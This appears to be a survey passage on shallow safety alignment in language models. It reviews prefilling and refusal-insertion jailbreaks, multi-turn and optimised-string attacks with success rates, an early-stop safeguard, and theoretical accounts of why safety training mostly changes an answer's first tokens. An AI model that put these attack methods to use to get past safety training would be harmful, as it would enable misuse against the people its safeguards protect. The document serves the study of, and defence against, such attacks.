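Each term is an average score within one combination of model and attack, with the harmless requests written in the same attack format. A value of 0 means successful attacks score like the typical harmful request, and 1 means they score like a harmless one. Park and colleagues compute this value twice, using the score before the first token and the average score over the answer, so each combination can be plotted as a point on a plane.

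The template attack succeeded 55.0% of the time on Llama, whose point is at (0.35, 0.84), and 58.3% of the time on Qwen, whose point is at (0.14, 0.31). Successful attacks on Llama looked fairly ordinary before the answer began and much more like harmless requests once it was under way, while those on Qwen moved less. On Mistral, optimised strings succeeded 56.7% of the time, but their point is at (0.30, −0.17), so the successful attacks moved slightly away from the harmless requests during the answer.

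These positions are quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the distance between the Llama and Qwen points runs from 0.24 to 1.03, and Qwen's distance from zero is not statistically significant. Only seven of the 12 points are reliably different from zero. The formula also shrinks the results when attacks succeed often, because the average over all harmful requests includes the successes. At a success rate of 80%, the numerator is only a fifth of the difference between successes and failures. Comparisons at similar success rates, like the ones above, avoid most of this distortion.

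### Stopping an answer early

Park and colleagues turned the crossing time into a simple safeguard. If the score hasn't crossed into refusal within the first five tokens, the program stops the answer and substitutes a standard refusal. This cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect varied widely by attack type. Success fell from 57.9% to 3.3% across the four models for the template and from 43.8% to 18.8% for optimised strings, but stayed at 17.1% for conversations over several turns.

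The rule never stopped an answer to a plain harmless question, but it stopped 46.0% of the answers to harmless requests in the attack formats, so it was responding partly to the format. A version that also required a low enough score before the first token reduced these false stops to 12.6%, but it lowered the attack success rate only to 22.5%.

These results also show that a score below zero is a poor sign of refusal. The rule stops any answer that hasn't crossed zero by the fifth token, so the answers to plain harmless questions must all have crossed by then, although the models had no reason to refuse them. The word lists probably explain this. Park and colleagues split phrases such as "Step 1" into separate tokens and ignore their order, so digits and common word fragments count as signs of compliance wherever they occur. A score of zero means only that two somewhat arbitrary averages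 are equal.

When Park and colleagues added words to the lists or removed them, the AUC changed by at most 0.018, but they tested this on only 60 requests to Llama, few of which led to a successful attack. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the score moved in the expected direction relative to an internal signal of refusal. Both exceptions involved Qwen. Lists derived from the models' actual answers worked very well on the attack that produced those answers, but their AUCs on other attacks were only about 0.53 to 0.73. All the lists are in English.

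The method needs the logits of all the listed words, which restricts it mainly to open-weight models, because commercial services often return only the most likely tokens at each step. When Park and colleagues kept only the top 20 tokens, 2% to 3% of the refusing tokens remained, and the scores had almost no relation to the full ones.

Multi-turn conversations expose the most serious gap. The rule stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks, so in every one the score had crossed to the refusing side within five tokens, yet the models still gave harmful answers.

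## What the model does once a harmful answer has begun

Those multi-turn attacks show that the opening of an answer doesn't determine the rest. Researchers study the later tokens separately by prefilling the first *k* tokens and letting the model continue.

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt *x* is a sum over all possible openings *o* of *k* tokens:

P(harm | x) = Σ P(o | x) · P(harm | x, o)

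Safety training can make this sum small by making complying openings rare, which lowers the first factor, or by making harm unlikely even after such an opening, which lowers the second. An ordinary test measures only the whole sum, but prefilling measures the second factor alone because it fixes the opening.

### The first forty tokens

Qi and colleagues ran this test with the same harmful answers they had used to plot the divergence. They fixed the first *k* tokens of each answer, sampled a continuation and had GPT-4 judge the result. For the aligned versions of Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024), the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as *k* increased. The table gives the figures for Llama-2-7B.

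| Prefilled tokens | Harmful answers (%) | Odds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 42.1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 1.28 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 1.33 |

Most of the rise comes from the first five prefilled tokens. They multiply the odds of harm by about 48, even if the starting rate is the 1.5% that Qi and colleagues measured before fine-tuning rather than the table's zero. The next 35 tokens multiply the odds by only 1.8.

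The rate also levels off well below 100%. After 40 harmful tokens, 43% of the answers were still not harmful, so either safety training still has some effect at that point or some of these answers would have been harmless without it. The base model's rate after the same 40 tokens would help to decide between these explanations. Without prefilling, the base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, and a harmful opening would presumably raise that rate. If it rose to 95%, for example, safety training would still be preventing two out of five harmful answers.

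### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from 40 tokens, only a sentence or two, to 2,500. Aligned models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write them for the requests in four benchmarks. The answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers then gave the first part of each answer to the model under test and searched its next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase.

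The tests covered nine open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. On AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, most models refused about 100% of the time with no prefill and less than 10% of the time with a 25-token prefill. The models that failed this way included OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025). With a 500-token prefill, the aligned Gemma-2-9B (2024) refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

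Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which they describe as deeply aligned. Its refusal rate fell below 25% with a 100-token prefill and to between 0% and 15% with longer ones. In some cases, Claude continued a prefill of 100 to 200 tokens with more than 4,000 tokens of harmful text.

These figures are counts of refusals, not of harmful answers, and the search misses any refusal that comes after the fiftieth token. This may partly explain why the collapse looks more complete here than in the results that GPT-4 judged.

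The content of the prefilled text probably matters too. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) prefilled the first 5 to 25 tokens of a reply that agrees to the request, instead of the start of a long harmful answer. The attack success rate averaged 49.6% across five models and all prefill lengths. That is high, but well below the near-total failure that Zhang and colleagues found at 25 tokens.

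Models continue harmful answers even when they can recognise the harm. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B whether the answer it had just been giving was harmful, it flagged 95% to 99.2% of the 500-token prefills, though it had refused to continue almost none of them. The question made the model somewhat overcautious. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that contain alarming words, it flagged 20.6% of requests when asked, whereas it refused 14.0% without the question. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence that the model's internal activations still represent the request as harmful under prefilling.

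Long prefills are an imperfect measure of how far into an answer safety training reaches. A 1,000-token prefill moves the model to position 1,001, but it also supplies 1,000 tokens of evidence that the answer is a compliant one. Refusal could fall because training never reached the later positions, or because the model has so much harmful text to follow. If position is the cause, the model should also rarely refuse when a short harmful passage appears late in an answer that has been safe until then, whereas if the amount of harmful text is the cause, it should refuse more often.

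### A harmful passage inside a refusal

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tests this case by cutting off a refusal at a random position, possibly many tokens in, then adding the first few tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Ordinary prefilling is the special case where the cut comes before the first token.

On the HEx-PHI requests, inserting a passage succeeded more than 75% of the time for the aligned versions of both Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-2-9B (2024). Longer passages generally succeeded more often, but even ten tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

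The paper also directly compares insertion with prefilling, using an aligned Llama-2-7B that had some further training on ordinary refusals. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Length of harmful passage (tokens) | Inserted into a refusal | Prefilled at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.6 | 75.3 |
| 50 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 75 | 83.6 | 81.6 |
| 100 | 85.8 | 84.3 |

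The two columns never differ by more than two percentage points, which is within the variation between runs, so the refusal in front of the harmful passage gave no measurable protection. Yet a few refusing words were enough to steer even the base models when nothing contradicted them. The model seems to follow the most recent passage regardless of what came before it.

The absolute success rates are probably too high. An attack counted as successful if the model's next 50 tokens contained none of a list of phrases that typically begin a refusal. It could therefore count as successful even if the model went back to explaining why the request is illegal without apologizing again. A refusal with no harmful passage added could also count as a success if it was cut off late enough that the next 50 tokens wouldn't normally contain one of those phrases. Measuring how often this happens would give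 a baseline.

Prefilling results for nearly the same model suggest how much the scoring matters. Qi and colleagues, using GPT-4 as the judge, found a success rate of 56.1% after 20 tokens on the same benchmark, compared with 75.3% after 25 tokens here. The extra training and slightly longer prefill may account for some of the difference. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable than either column alone because the same rule scored both, but it could still be somewhat off, since the rule may inflate the insertion figures more. A return to the middle of a refusal is more likely when the answer already contains one.

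### How much depth explains

Qi and colleagues claim that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and that training should extend its effect further into the answer. The insertion result bears differently on each claim.

An aligned model's tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has begun fits well with the diagnosis that safety training left the probabilities later in an answer close to the base model's, since base models continue whatever passage is under way. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* calls this tendency autoregressive consistency and argues that it also explains why training stays shallow. A model trained at every position in every kind of answer would be harder to redirect.

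Qi and colleagues call a model deeply aligned if the rest of a harmful answer stays unlikely after any number of its tokens. Depth defined this way is an incomplete remedy because it covers only answers that are harmful from the first token. Harmful passages can also begin later in an answer. A refusal of 200 tokens, for example, has 200 points after its opening at which one could begin. A model could meet the definition perfectly without having learned anything about those points.

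Evidence so far suggests that learning to stop in one situation carries over only partly to others. Models retrained to recover from a prefilled opening remain more vulnerable to insertion. The insertion paper concludes that training should teach models to break off harmful text wherever it occurs. On this view, training has to cover more than distance from the start of the answer.

These extra branches add little practical danger, because an aligned model is very unlikely to enter them on its own. Suppose the chance of starting a harmful passage is one in a million at each token of a 200-token refusal, and the model then continues harmfully 80% of the time. The branches would then add 0.00016 to the probability of harm, or about one answer in 6,000. In the toy tree, the complying opening contributed 0.018, more than a hundred times as much.

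### Who can set the opening tokens

Both experiments require control over the model's own answer, which most chatbot users don't have. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes such control as a different threat from a jailbreak that works through the prompt. Insertion is even more demanding, because someone has to interrupt a refusal and rewrite it.

The restriction doesn't apply to open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can choose every token of its answer. Nearly all the measurements above come from such models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguard, which checks the answer as the model writes it, cannot protect an open-weight model, since the user can switch it off.

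The provider of a hosted model decides whether developers can prefill its responses. Anthropic used to offer this as an official feature. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, online in 2025, recommended prefilling for skipping preambles, enforcing output formats such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Qi and colleagues had warned in 2024 that people could exploit the feature. It allowed Zhang and colleagues to test Claude Sonnet 4 even though the model's parameters are not public.

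Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude 4.6 and later models return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. The page lists other ways to control the output, such as structured outputs and system prompt instructions. Anthropic still documents prefilling for the older models that support it.

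The objection is therefore a serious one for current Claude models. An outside user can no longer repeat the Claude Sonnet 4 experiment on them through Anthropic's own interface, and the experiment's refusal rates are a poor guide to what that user could achieve. But blocking prefills doesn't change how likely a model is to continue a given opening harmfully, so the model could still continue harmfully if it reached a complying opening some other way.

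A prompt can also lead the model to begin a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues point out that the strings attackers add to a request are usually optimised to make a complying opening more likely, after which the model continues on its own. On the aligned Llama-2-7B, these strings succeeded for 36.5% of the HEx-PHI requests, close to the 42.1% for prefilling five tokens.

Finding such strings normally requires access to a model's parameters, but other attacks need only the ability to send messages. Zhang and colleagues tried two of these attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. The attacks succeeded 18% and 40% of the time on Llama-2-7B, and 70% and 88% of the time on Gemma-2-9B. A user can therefore get harmful answers from these models without prefilling the opening tokens. The results don't prove that the attacks exploit the same weakness as prefilling, since the model may also be less likely to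 recognize a reworded request as harmful.

Prefilling exaggerates the risk when the model would be very unlikely to produce the opening on its own, because it replaces P(o | x) in the formula with 1. If five prefilled tokens have a combined probability of one in a million under the aligned model, and harm follows 42% of the time, that opening contributes only 0.00000042 to the total probability of harm.

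### Prefilled tests of newer models

Developers can still prefill their own models internally. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic found "a few minor regressions" in susceptibility to prefilling and to harmful system prompts, compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Resistance to misuse and most other measures of alignment improved. A model can therefore become safer in most respects while becoming slightly easier to steer by writing the start of its answer, and a test without prefills would miss that regression.

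Prefilled tests may also become harder to interpret as models improve, because the model may detect that it didn't write the text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studied this in Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) using prefills that went against the model's preferences. When asked, the model identified between 9% and 35% of them as text it hadn't written, and it never wrongly flagged an answer of its own. Models also often returned to their usual behaviour without mentioning that anything was wrong.

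A model that abandons a prefilled harmful answer because the text is out of character may still continue one that it began itself, so testing with prefills could make it look safer than it is. UK AISI found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Rewriting the prefill in the model's own style would therefore make it harder for the model to spot, but the model might still resist it.

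The small open-weight models above showed little sign of such resistance, since most of them continued text that a different model had written. For newer models, a low success rate after prefilling is harder to interpret, because safety training may now cover later tokens, or the model may be reacting to words it would not have generated itself.

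## Why training leaves later tokens nearly unchanged

Qi and colleagues explain informally why safety training might leave the probabilities of later tokens in a harmful answer close to the base model's. People rarely write a fine-tuning example that gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. In RLHF, the model learns only from answers it writes itself. Once it opens nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it almost never writes the harmful continuations that training would penalize. In the toy tree, 700 of every 1,000 answers sampled from the base model reach the second token of the complying branch, compared with 20 after training.

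Two papers from 2026 express this kind of reasoning mathematically. One studies reinforcement learning and attributes the problem to how early in an answer its harmfulness is determined. The other studies supervised fine-tuning and DPO and attributes the problem to how predictable later tokens are.

### Expected harm, token by token

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives every finished answer a harm score between 0 and 1. The conditional expected harm after *t* tokens is the average score over all the ways the model might finish the answer from there:

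h_t = average of Harm(y) over the model's continuations of y₁ … y_t

This quantity starts at the model's overall rate of harm, h₀, and ends at the score of the finished answer. Each token moves it up or down by h_t − h_{t−1}. These changes average out to zero, because h_{t−1} is already the average over the possible next tokens. The average squared change is the harm information at that position:

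I_t = average of (h_t − h_{t−1})²

Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information of all the positions adds up to the total variance of the harm score.

In the trained version of the toy tree, the expected harm before the first token, h₀, is 0.018. A refusing first token lowers it to 0. A complying one raises it to 0.9, after which the second token moves it to 0 or 1. Harm information is 0.016 at the first token and 0.0018 at the second.

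Young next asks how much each position contributes to the gradient of expected harm, which reinforcement learning follows downhill. When the model chooses token *t*, the earlier changes in expected harm have already happened and the later ones average to zero. Only the change at position *t* matters, which gives

gradient from position t = average over y₁ … y_{t−1} of Cov( h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}) )

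Here ∇ log P is the direction to move the parameters to make the token more likely. The covariance is large when the possible next tokens lead to very different amounts of harm. If they all lead to the same amount, the covariance is zero and training doesn't favor any of them.

The table applies this to the toy tree before and after training. The gradient at the first position is with respect to the complying token's logit, and the gradient at the second is with respect to the harmful token's logit.

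| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing at the first token | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Harm information at the first token | 0.170 | 0.016 |
| Harm information at the second token | 0.063 | 0.0018 |
| Gradient at the first token | 0.189 | 0.018 |
| Gradient at the second token | 0.063 | 0.0018 |

Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of opening tokens that fully determine an answer's harm score. After the horizon, h_t stays constant, so the harm information and the covariance are both zero, and later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. This result is the zero-gradient theorem. In the toy tree the horizon is two, so a third token would receive no training signal. If the opening tokens mostly but not fully determine the harm, the gradient at a position is at most a constant times the square root of the harm information at that position. Young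 concludes that standard training cannot produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality" when the horizon is short.

### Whether the opening settles the outcome

The theorem's condition is very strict because the opening tokens must determine the harm of every answer the model could write. No token has zero probability, so in principle these answers include refusals that turn into instructions and compliant openings that end in a refusal. In a real model, the exact horizon is therefore close to the maximum length of an answer, and the part of the theory that applies is the square-root bound, which allows a small gradient at later tokens.

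Harm information can be small because the outcome is already settled, or because the model rarely writes the openings that leave it unsettled. Prefilling helps distinguish these cases. When prefilled with 40 harmful tokens, the aligned Llama-2-7B (2023) gave a harmful answer 57% of the time. The variance of the outcome at that point could be as high as 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245, just below the maximum of 0.25, although it would be lower if some requests always led to harm and others never did. The later tokens of these answers may therefore strongly affect the outcome. They have little weight in the gradient because the model almost never writes the first 40 tokens itself, as Qi and colleagues explained informally.

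The toy tree shows the same effect. Training changed only the first token, yet the gradient at the second token fell by a factor of 35. Relative to the first token's gradient, it fell from a third in the base model to a tenth in the trained model. Harm information depends on what the model currently writes, so the signal for later tokens is strongest at the start of training, before most responses open with a refusal.

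The toy tree is relevant to Young's claim that shallow alignment is optimal when the horizon is short. Of all the ways to reduce the tree's harm from 0.63 to 0.018, the exact solution to the RLHF problem has the lowest KL divergence from the base model, at 0.89. It refuses at the first token 80% of the time and, after a complying opening, gives a harmful answer only 9% of the time. The shallow version has a divergence of 1.09 and still gives a harmful answer 90% of the time after that opening.

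Optimal training would therefore change the model's probabilities wherever the outcome is still open. If real training leaves those positions unchanged, the more likely reason is that it stops short of the optimum, because the gradient on rare continuations shrinks before they have changed much. Young's claim that leaving later tokens unchanged is optimal holds for tokens that come after the harm is already determined.

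Young also estimates how far the model diverges from the base model once training converges. At each position, the divergence is at most proportional to λ²I_t, where λ is the weight on harm relative to the divergence penalty. This result assumes that λ is small. In the toy tree, a λ of 0.1 would reduce harm only from 63% to 61%, and reducing it to 1.8% takes a λ of about 4.5. Real safety training, however, makes large changes, as the refusal margins of small models show. The estimate also averages over answers the model itself writes, so it doesn't directly explain the divergence that Qi and colleagues measured within another model's harmful answers.

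The main estimate also assumes that each position has its own parameters. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so an update that changes the first token also affects the hundredth. Young accounts for shared weights in an appendix and calls the resulting changes to later tokens incidental. Changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with harm, but this follows from defining the horizon as the point after which expected harm no longer varies.

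Sharing weights leads to a testable prediction. The aligned model's later probabilities should differ from the base model's, but after harmful text it should be no more likely than the base model to produce a recovery token such as "Sorry". Young proposes measuring both the divergence and the probability of recovery at each position. If the prediction holds, high divergence at later positions would not by itself be evidence of deep alignment.

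### Tokens the base model already expects

Young's gradient describes training on answers that the model writes itself. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually train on a fixed set of answers, so the rarity of harmful openings in the model's own writing doesn't affect them in the same way. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* offers a different explanation for why these methods leave later tokens nearly unchanged.

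The paper says that a base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of answers if, after some position in an answer, it gives each next token a probability close to 1. Formally, for any ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model always gives the answer's actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

Near-certainty weakens training because of how softmax works. If p_i is the probability of token i and z_j is the logit of token j, then

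∂p_i / ∂z_j = p_i(1 − p_i) when i = j, and −p_i p_j otherwise

When one token has almost all the probability, every one of these derivatives is close to zero. The paper shows that their squares add up to less than 2ε. The gradient of a late token's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters is then at most

C √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

where C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. With ε at 0.01, the bound is about 0.14C.

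Supervised fine-tuning adds up these gradients over the tokens of a refusal, so the late tokens contribute little. DPO uses the gradients of both the preferred refusal and the rejected harmful answer. If the late tokens of both are predictable, their contributions are small too. The paper extends this result to many updates because each update barely changes the confident late predictions, so they remain confident for the next one. This argument works with shared weights, but it requires the parameters to move only a limited distance in total, so the permitted learning rate shrinks in proportion to the number of updates.

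Real models are far less certain than the proof assumes. The paper measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B (2023) and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) gave to each token in the refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, then levelled off at around 0.5. The paper calls this evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption and notes that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible.

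The proof depends on the probability of the exact token, not on the coherence of the text. With ε at 0.5, the bound is 2C, which is weaker than the limit of √2 · C that applies to any token. If later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, the gradient on a token's own logit (1 − P) also averages 0.5, however the individual probabilities vary. For an early token, this gradient can't exceed 1. By this measure, differences in confidence can make the average early gradient at most twice the average late one, and a refusal usually has many more late tokens than early ones.

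Something else must therefore help concentrate the change at the start. Refusals may be more alike in their openings than in their later wording. If so, gradients from different examples would reinforce each other at the first tokens and partly cancel out later.

The content of the training data may matter more than how predictable the later tokens are. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals, every late token continues a refusal, so even a large gradient on those tokens would mainly teach the model how to finish a refusal. The data contain no examples of breaking off a harmful answer after starting it.

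DPO data can include harmful answers, but DPO gives every token in a pair of answers the same weight, σ(−βk). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^{−u}), β is a constant the developer sets, and k is how far training has widened the log-probability gap between the two answers. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.018 once βk reaches 4. The model can widen the gap by changing only the first token's probability, which also weakens the training signal for every later token.

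### Telling the two explanations apart

The two theories make the same prediction for most tokens. The table shows how large a training signal each theory predicts, depending on whether the answer's harm is settled and how predictable the next token is.

| Harm | Next token | Young's account | Autoregressive consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still open | Hard to predict | Can be large | Large |
| Still open | Nearly certain | Small | Small |
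| Settled | Hard to predict | None | Large |
| Settled | Nearly certain | None | Small |

They differ clearly only when the harm is settled but the wording is not, as in the later sentences of many refusals. One experiment could fine-tune two copies of a base model on refusals with identical openings, using stock phrases after the opening for one copy and varied, less predictable wording for the other. If predictability limits training, the second copy should diverge more from the base model at late positions. Prefilling both copies with the start of a harmful answer would then show whether the extra divergence makes the second copy any better at abandoning that answer.

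A second experiment could use reinforcement learning and move the point in the answer where its harm is decided, while keeping the base model's confidence at each position about the same. If Young's account is right, the largest change from training should move with that point.

*ShallowDefend* ran an experiment close to this second test. When the models wrote an assessment before deciding whether to help, the divergence peaked near the decision instead of at the opening. This result fits both Young's account and the other explanation, because the untrained model also has difficulty predicting a choice between complying and refusing. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model, since developers often use supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

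### Late tokens that training changed too little

Bach and colleagues describe the later positions as undertrained and give two reasons their gradients might be weaker. First, early tokens have shorter chains of computation behind them. Second, every later prediction depends on these tokens, so the parameters that affect early tokens receive gradients from many parts of the answer.

The first reason is doubtful for transformers, the type of network behind these models, because every position passes through the same number of layers and can draw directly on any earlier position. The second is correct but incomplete, because all positions share the same weights, so a gradient from an early token also changes later outputs.

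Another problem with Bach and colleagues' formula for accumulated error is that it counts a successful change at the opening as an error. The formula adds up the divergence between the aligned and base models at all earlier positions, weighted by how strongly each one influences the current token, and that divergence measures how much training changed the model.

Their best evidence comes from an intervention on the aligned Llama 3.1 8B (2024). At each step, they lowered the logits of tokens that were more probable under the base model than under the aligned one, in proportion to the difference between the two models. With four prefilled tokens, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by no more than about one percentage point, though the score on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic language, fell from 53.3% to 48.6%.

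This result is relevant to Young's prediction because the intervention only exaggerates differences that already exist between the two models. If the differences after a harmful opening had nothing to do with safety, exaggerating them should not make the model safer. The aligned model therefore seems to have learned something about how to recover, but too weakly to recover without the intervention.

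However, the evidence covers only a short prefill. The intervention began at the fifth token, where ordinary safety training may still have some effect, and a single refusing word there could steer the rest of the answer. The intervention was also drastic, with divergence from the base model falling from about 10 to 6 over the course of an answer but staying at least five times its level without the intervention. Some answers may have been safe only because the intervention disrupted them, and most of the general benchmarks would not detect damage to long answers.

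### Early signals in the preference data

Training might also focus on openings because good and bad answers in the data are easy to tell apart early on. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that described shallow safety alignment, tested this in *Shallow Preference Signals* by cutting off the ends of both answers in each preference pair. They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B (2024) on the shortened pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The table gives the safety scores in percent.

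| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2 | 76.3 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow | 67.3 | 66.2 | 60.8 |
| SHP (answers written by people) | 79.1 | 80.5 | 75.9 |

The first half of each answer was about as useful as the whole. The first quarter was clearly worse on three of the four datasets, but still useful.

DPO showed a similar pattern on general instructions. Before DPO, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) had a length-corrected win rate of 21.5% against a standard set of answers. Training on full answers raised it to 24.9%, and training on only the first half of each answer raised it to 25.2%. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, which was no improvement.

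In another experiment, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B (2024) generated the first part of each answer, and the model from before DPO generated the rest. At the same divergence from the earlier model, these answers received a higher reward than answers generated entirely by a blend of the two models. Much of the gain from DPO was therefore in the first part of the answers.

A reward model that can judge an answer by its opening may do so even when the harm comes later. Young acknowledges that a reward model may have a harm horizon of its own as an artefact of its training. Reinforcement learning would then provide little signal about later tokens, even if they significantly affected how harmful the answer was.

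Half of a long answer can be hundreds of tokens, so the truncation experiments don't show that only the first few tokens matter. They also don't show that the second half carries less information, because an answer that starts well usually continues well, and either half might be enough to train a reward model. Training reward models only on the second halves would help settle this.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues included the human-written answers to check whether the early signal came from language models generating text one token at a time. The signal also appeared in the human answers, so machine generation doesn't fully explain it. But people usually write from beginning to end too, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of writing order.

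### Refusal as a Markov chain

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, ask how far into a response refusal training needs to reach. They treat a language model as a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Here the state is the text within the model's context window. They use "safety depth" to mean the position in the response at which the model refuses.

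In their model of fine-tuning, each step makes the chain more likely to stay in a refusal state, by an amount that shrinks by a factor γ every time. They set out to show that refusal states eventually become almost absorbing, which means that the chain leaves them with a probability of at most δ. The number of steps must exceed

ln(δ(1 − γ)) / ln γ − 1

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, this takes 65 steps. The summed updates can push a probability above one, to about 1.4 in the paper's example, so the numerical experiments rescale the probabilities.

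That example has one refusing state and one ordinary state. Before training, the chain stays in the refusing state with probability 0.7 and moves from the ordinary state to the refusing one with probability 0.2. Training raises the probability of staying towards one but leaves the probability of moving at 0.2. This is much like shallow alignment, where refusals become more stable but the model gets no better at recovering once it has started to write something else.

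The share of answers that reach a refusal then depends on the probability of recovery, which is an invented number in this example. At 0.2 per step, 99% of answers that start in the ordinary state reach a refusal within 20 steps, compared with 2% at 0.001 per step.

The theory describes what follows if training favours refusal in certain states, but it doesn't explain why training favours those states over others. Young makes a similar criticism of a later version of the work. The analysis also assumes that a model never leaves a refusal, so its guarantee doesn't cover cases where someone inserts a harmful passage and forces the chain into a new state.

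### Models that do not write from left to right

Masked diffusion language models make it possible to separate the start of an answer from the start of the writing, because the first token they write can be anywhere in the answer. They begin with an answer that is all blanks and predict every blank at once. In the experiments below, the model then fixed one token per step, at the position where it was most confident, and updated its predictions for the rest.

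Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, measured the ratio of the total probability of refusing words to that of complying words across all the blanks. Before the model had written anything, this ratio was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In one comparison, it separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.86 for LLaDA-8B (2025) and 0.90 for Dream-7B (2025).

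The tendency to refuse can therefore be measured before the first token, but it may not be spread evenly over the answer. The analysis treats all the blanks as interchangeable at this stage, although the model's predictions can depend on position. A word like "sorry" is much more likely near the beginning of an answer than at the fiftieth token, so most of the probability of refusing could come from the first few positions.

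The researchers also interfered with the model as it wrote 128-token answers. At a chosen step, they replaced its predictions with tokens from a harmful answer, blanked them out again and let the model continue. The probabilities moved partly back towards refusal after interference at step 1, but not after interference at step 8, only 6% of the way through generation.

These models therefore also seem to have an early period in which they can still return to refusing, even though they don't write in a fixed order. Dream-7B started from the weights of a left-to-right model, but LLaDA-8B was trained as a diffusion model from the start, so left-to-right training doesn't seem to be necessary. But the effect of timing is hard to isolate. By step 8 the model has already fixed several tokens, so when interference comes later, the model also has more text to stay consistent with. Long prefills make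 timing hard to isolate for the same reason.

Young's argument also applies to these models, because expected harm can change after each new token, whatever order the model writes them in. The training signal should then be strongest at the steps that determine how harmful the answer is, wherever in the answer those steps place their tokens.

Diffusion training should spread the effect of safety training more evenly over the answer than autoregressive training does. It hides tokens at random, so the model often has to predict the later words of a refusal without seeing its opening. Those words are then harder to predict and should have larger gradients.

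The interference experiments can't test either prediction, because they compare different prompts and interventions on models that have already had safety training. A direct test would compare a diffusion model's probabilities before and after safety training, both by position in the answer and by the number of tokens already visible. If the change were largest when few tokens were visible, whatever their positions, the concentration of change at the start of ordinary answers would result mostly from writing order.

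## How much harmful probability lies beneath a refusal

Safety training can leave harmful continuations within a model's reach even when the model refuses every request in a test. For a prompt *x* and answers of *L* tokens, Kapoor and colleagues write their total probability, the harmful reachability, as

H_L(x) = Σ P(y₁ … y_L | x), over all continuations that a judge calls harmful

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 4 × 10³⁷ possible eight-token continuations. That is far too many to judge, so researchers either explore the most likely ones or draw samples.

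### Bounding the tree

Kapoor and colleagues explore the likely openings of a model's response with a method they call bounded continuation analysis. They rank the possible next tokens by probability and keep the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 99%, a rule they took from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025). They repeat this after each token they kept, until the openings are eight tokens long. A judge model labels each opening, and the total probability of the harmful ones is the estimate of harmful probability.

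The method labels the discarded probability "unknown". Unlike top-p sampling, which discards tokens in a similar way, it does not rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If the judge is right about every opening, the estimate is a lower bound on the harmful probability, and adding the unknown probability to it gives an upper bound.

If the tree keeps 99% of the probability at each of eight steps, it covers at least 0.99⁸, or 92.3%. Any part of the remaining 7.7% could be harmful, so an estimate of 0.002 would be compatible with any true value from 0.002 to 0.079. Like top-p sampling, the rule can miss harm completely. If the toy model refused with probability 0.995 at the first token, the tree would drop a complying branch with a harmful probability of 0.0045.

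The experiments also kept at most two tokens per step. This limits the tree to 256 openings, but the guarantee fails whenever the top two tokens' probabilities add up to less than 99%. If they add up to 90% at each of the eight steps, the tree covers 43% of the probability, and if they add up to 80%, it covers 17%.

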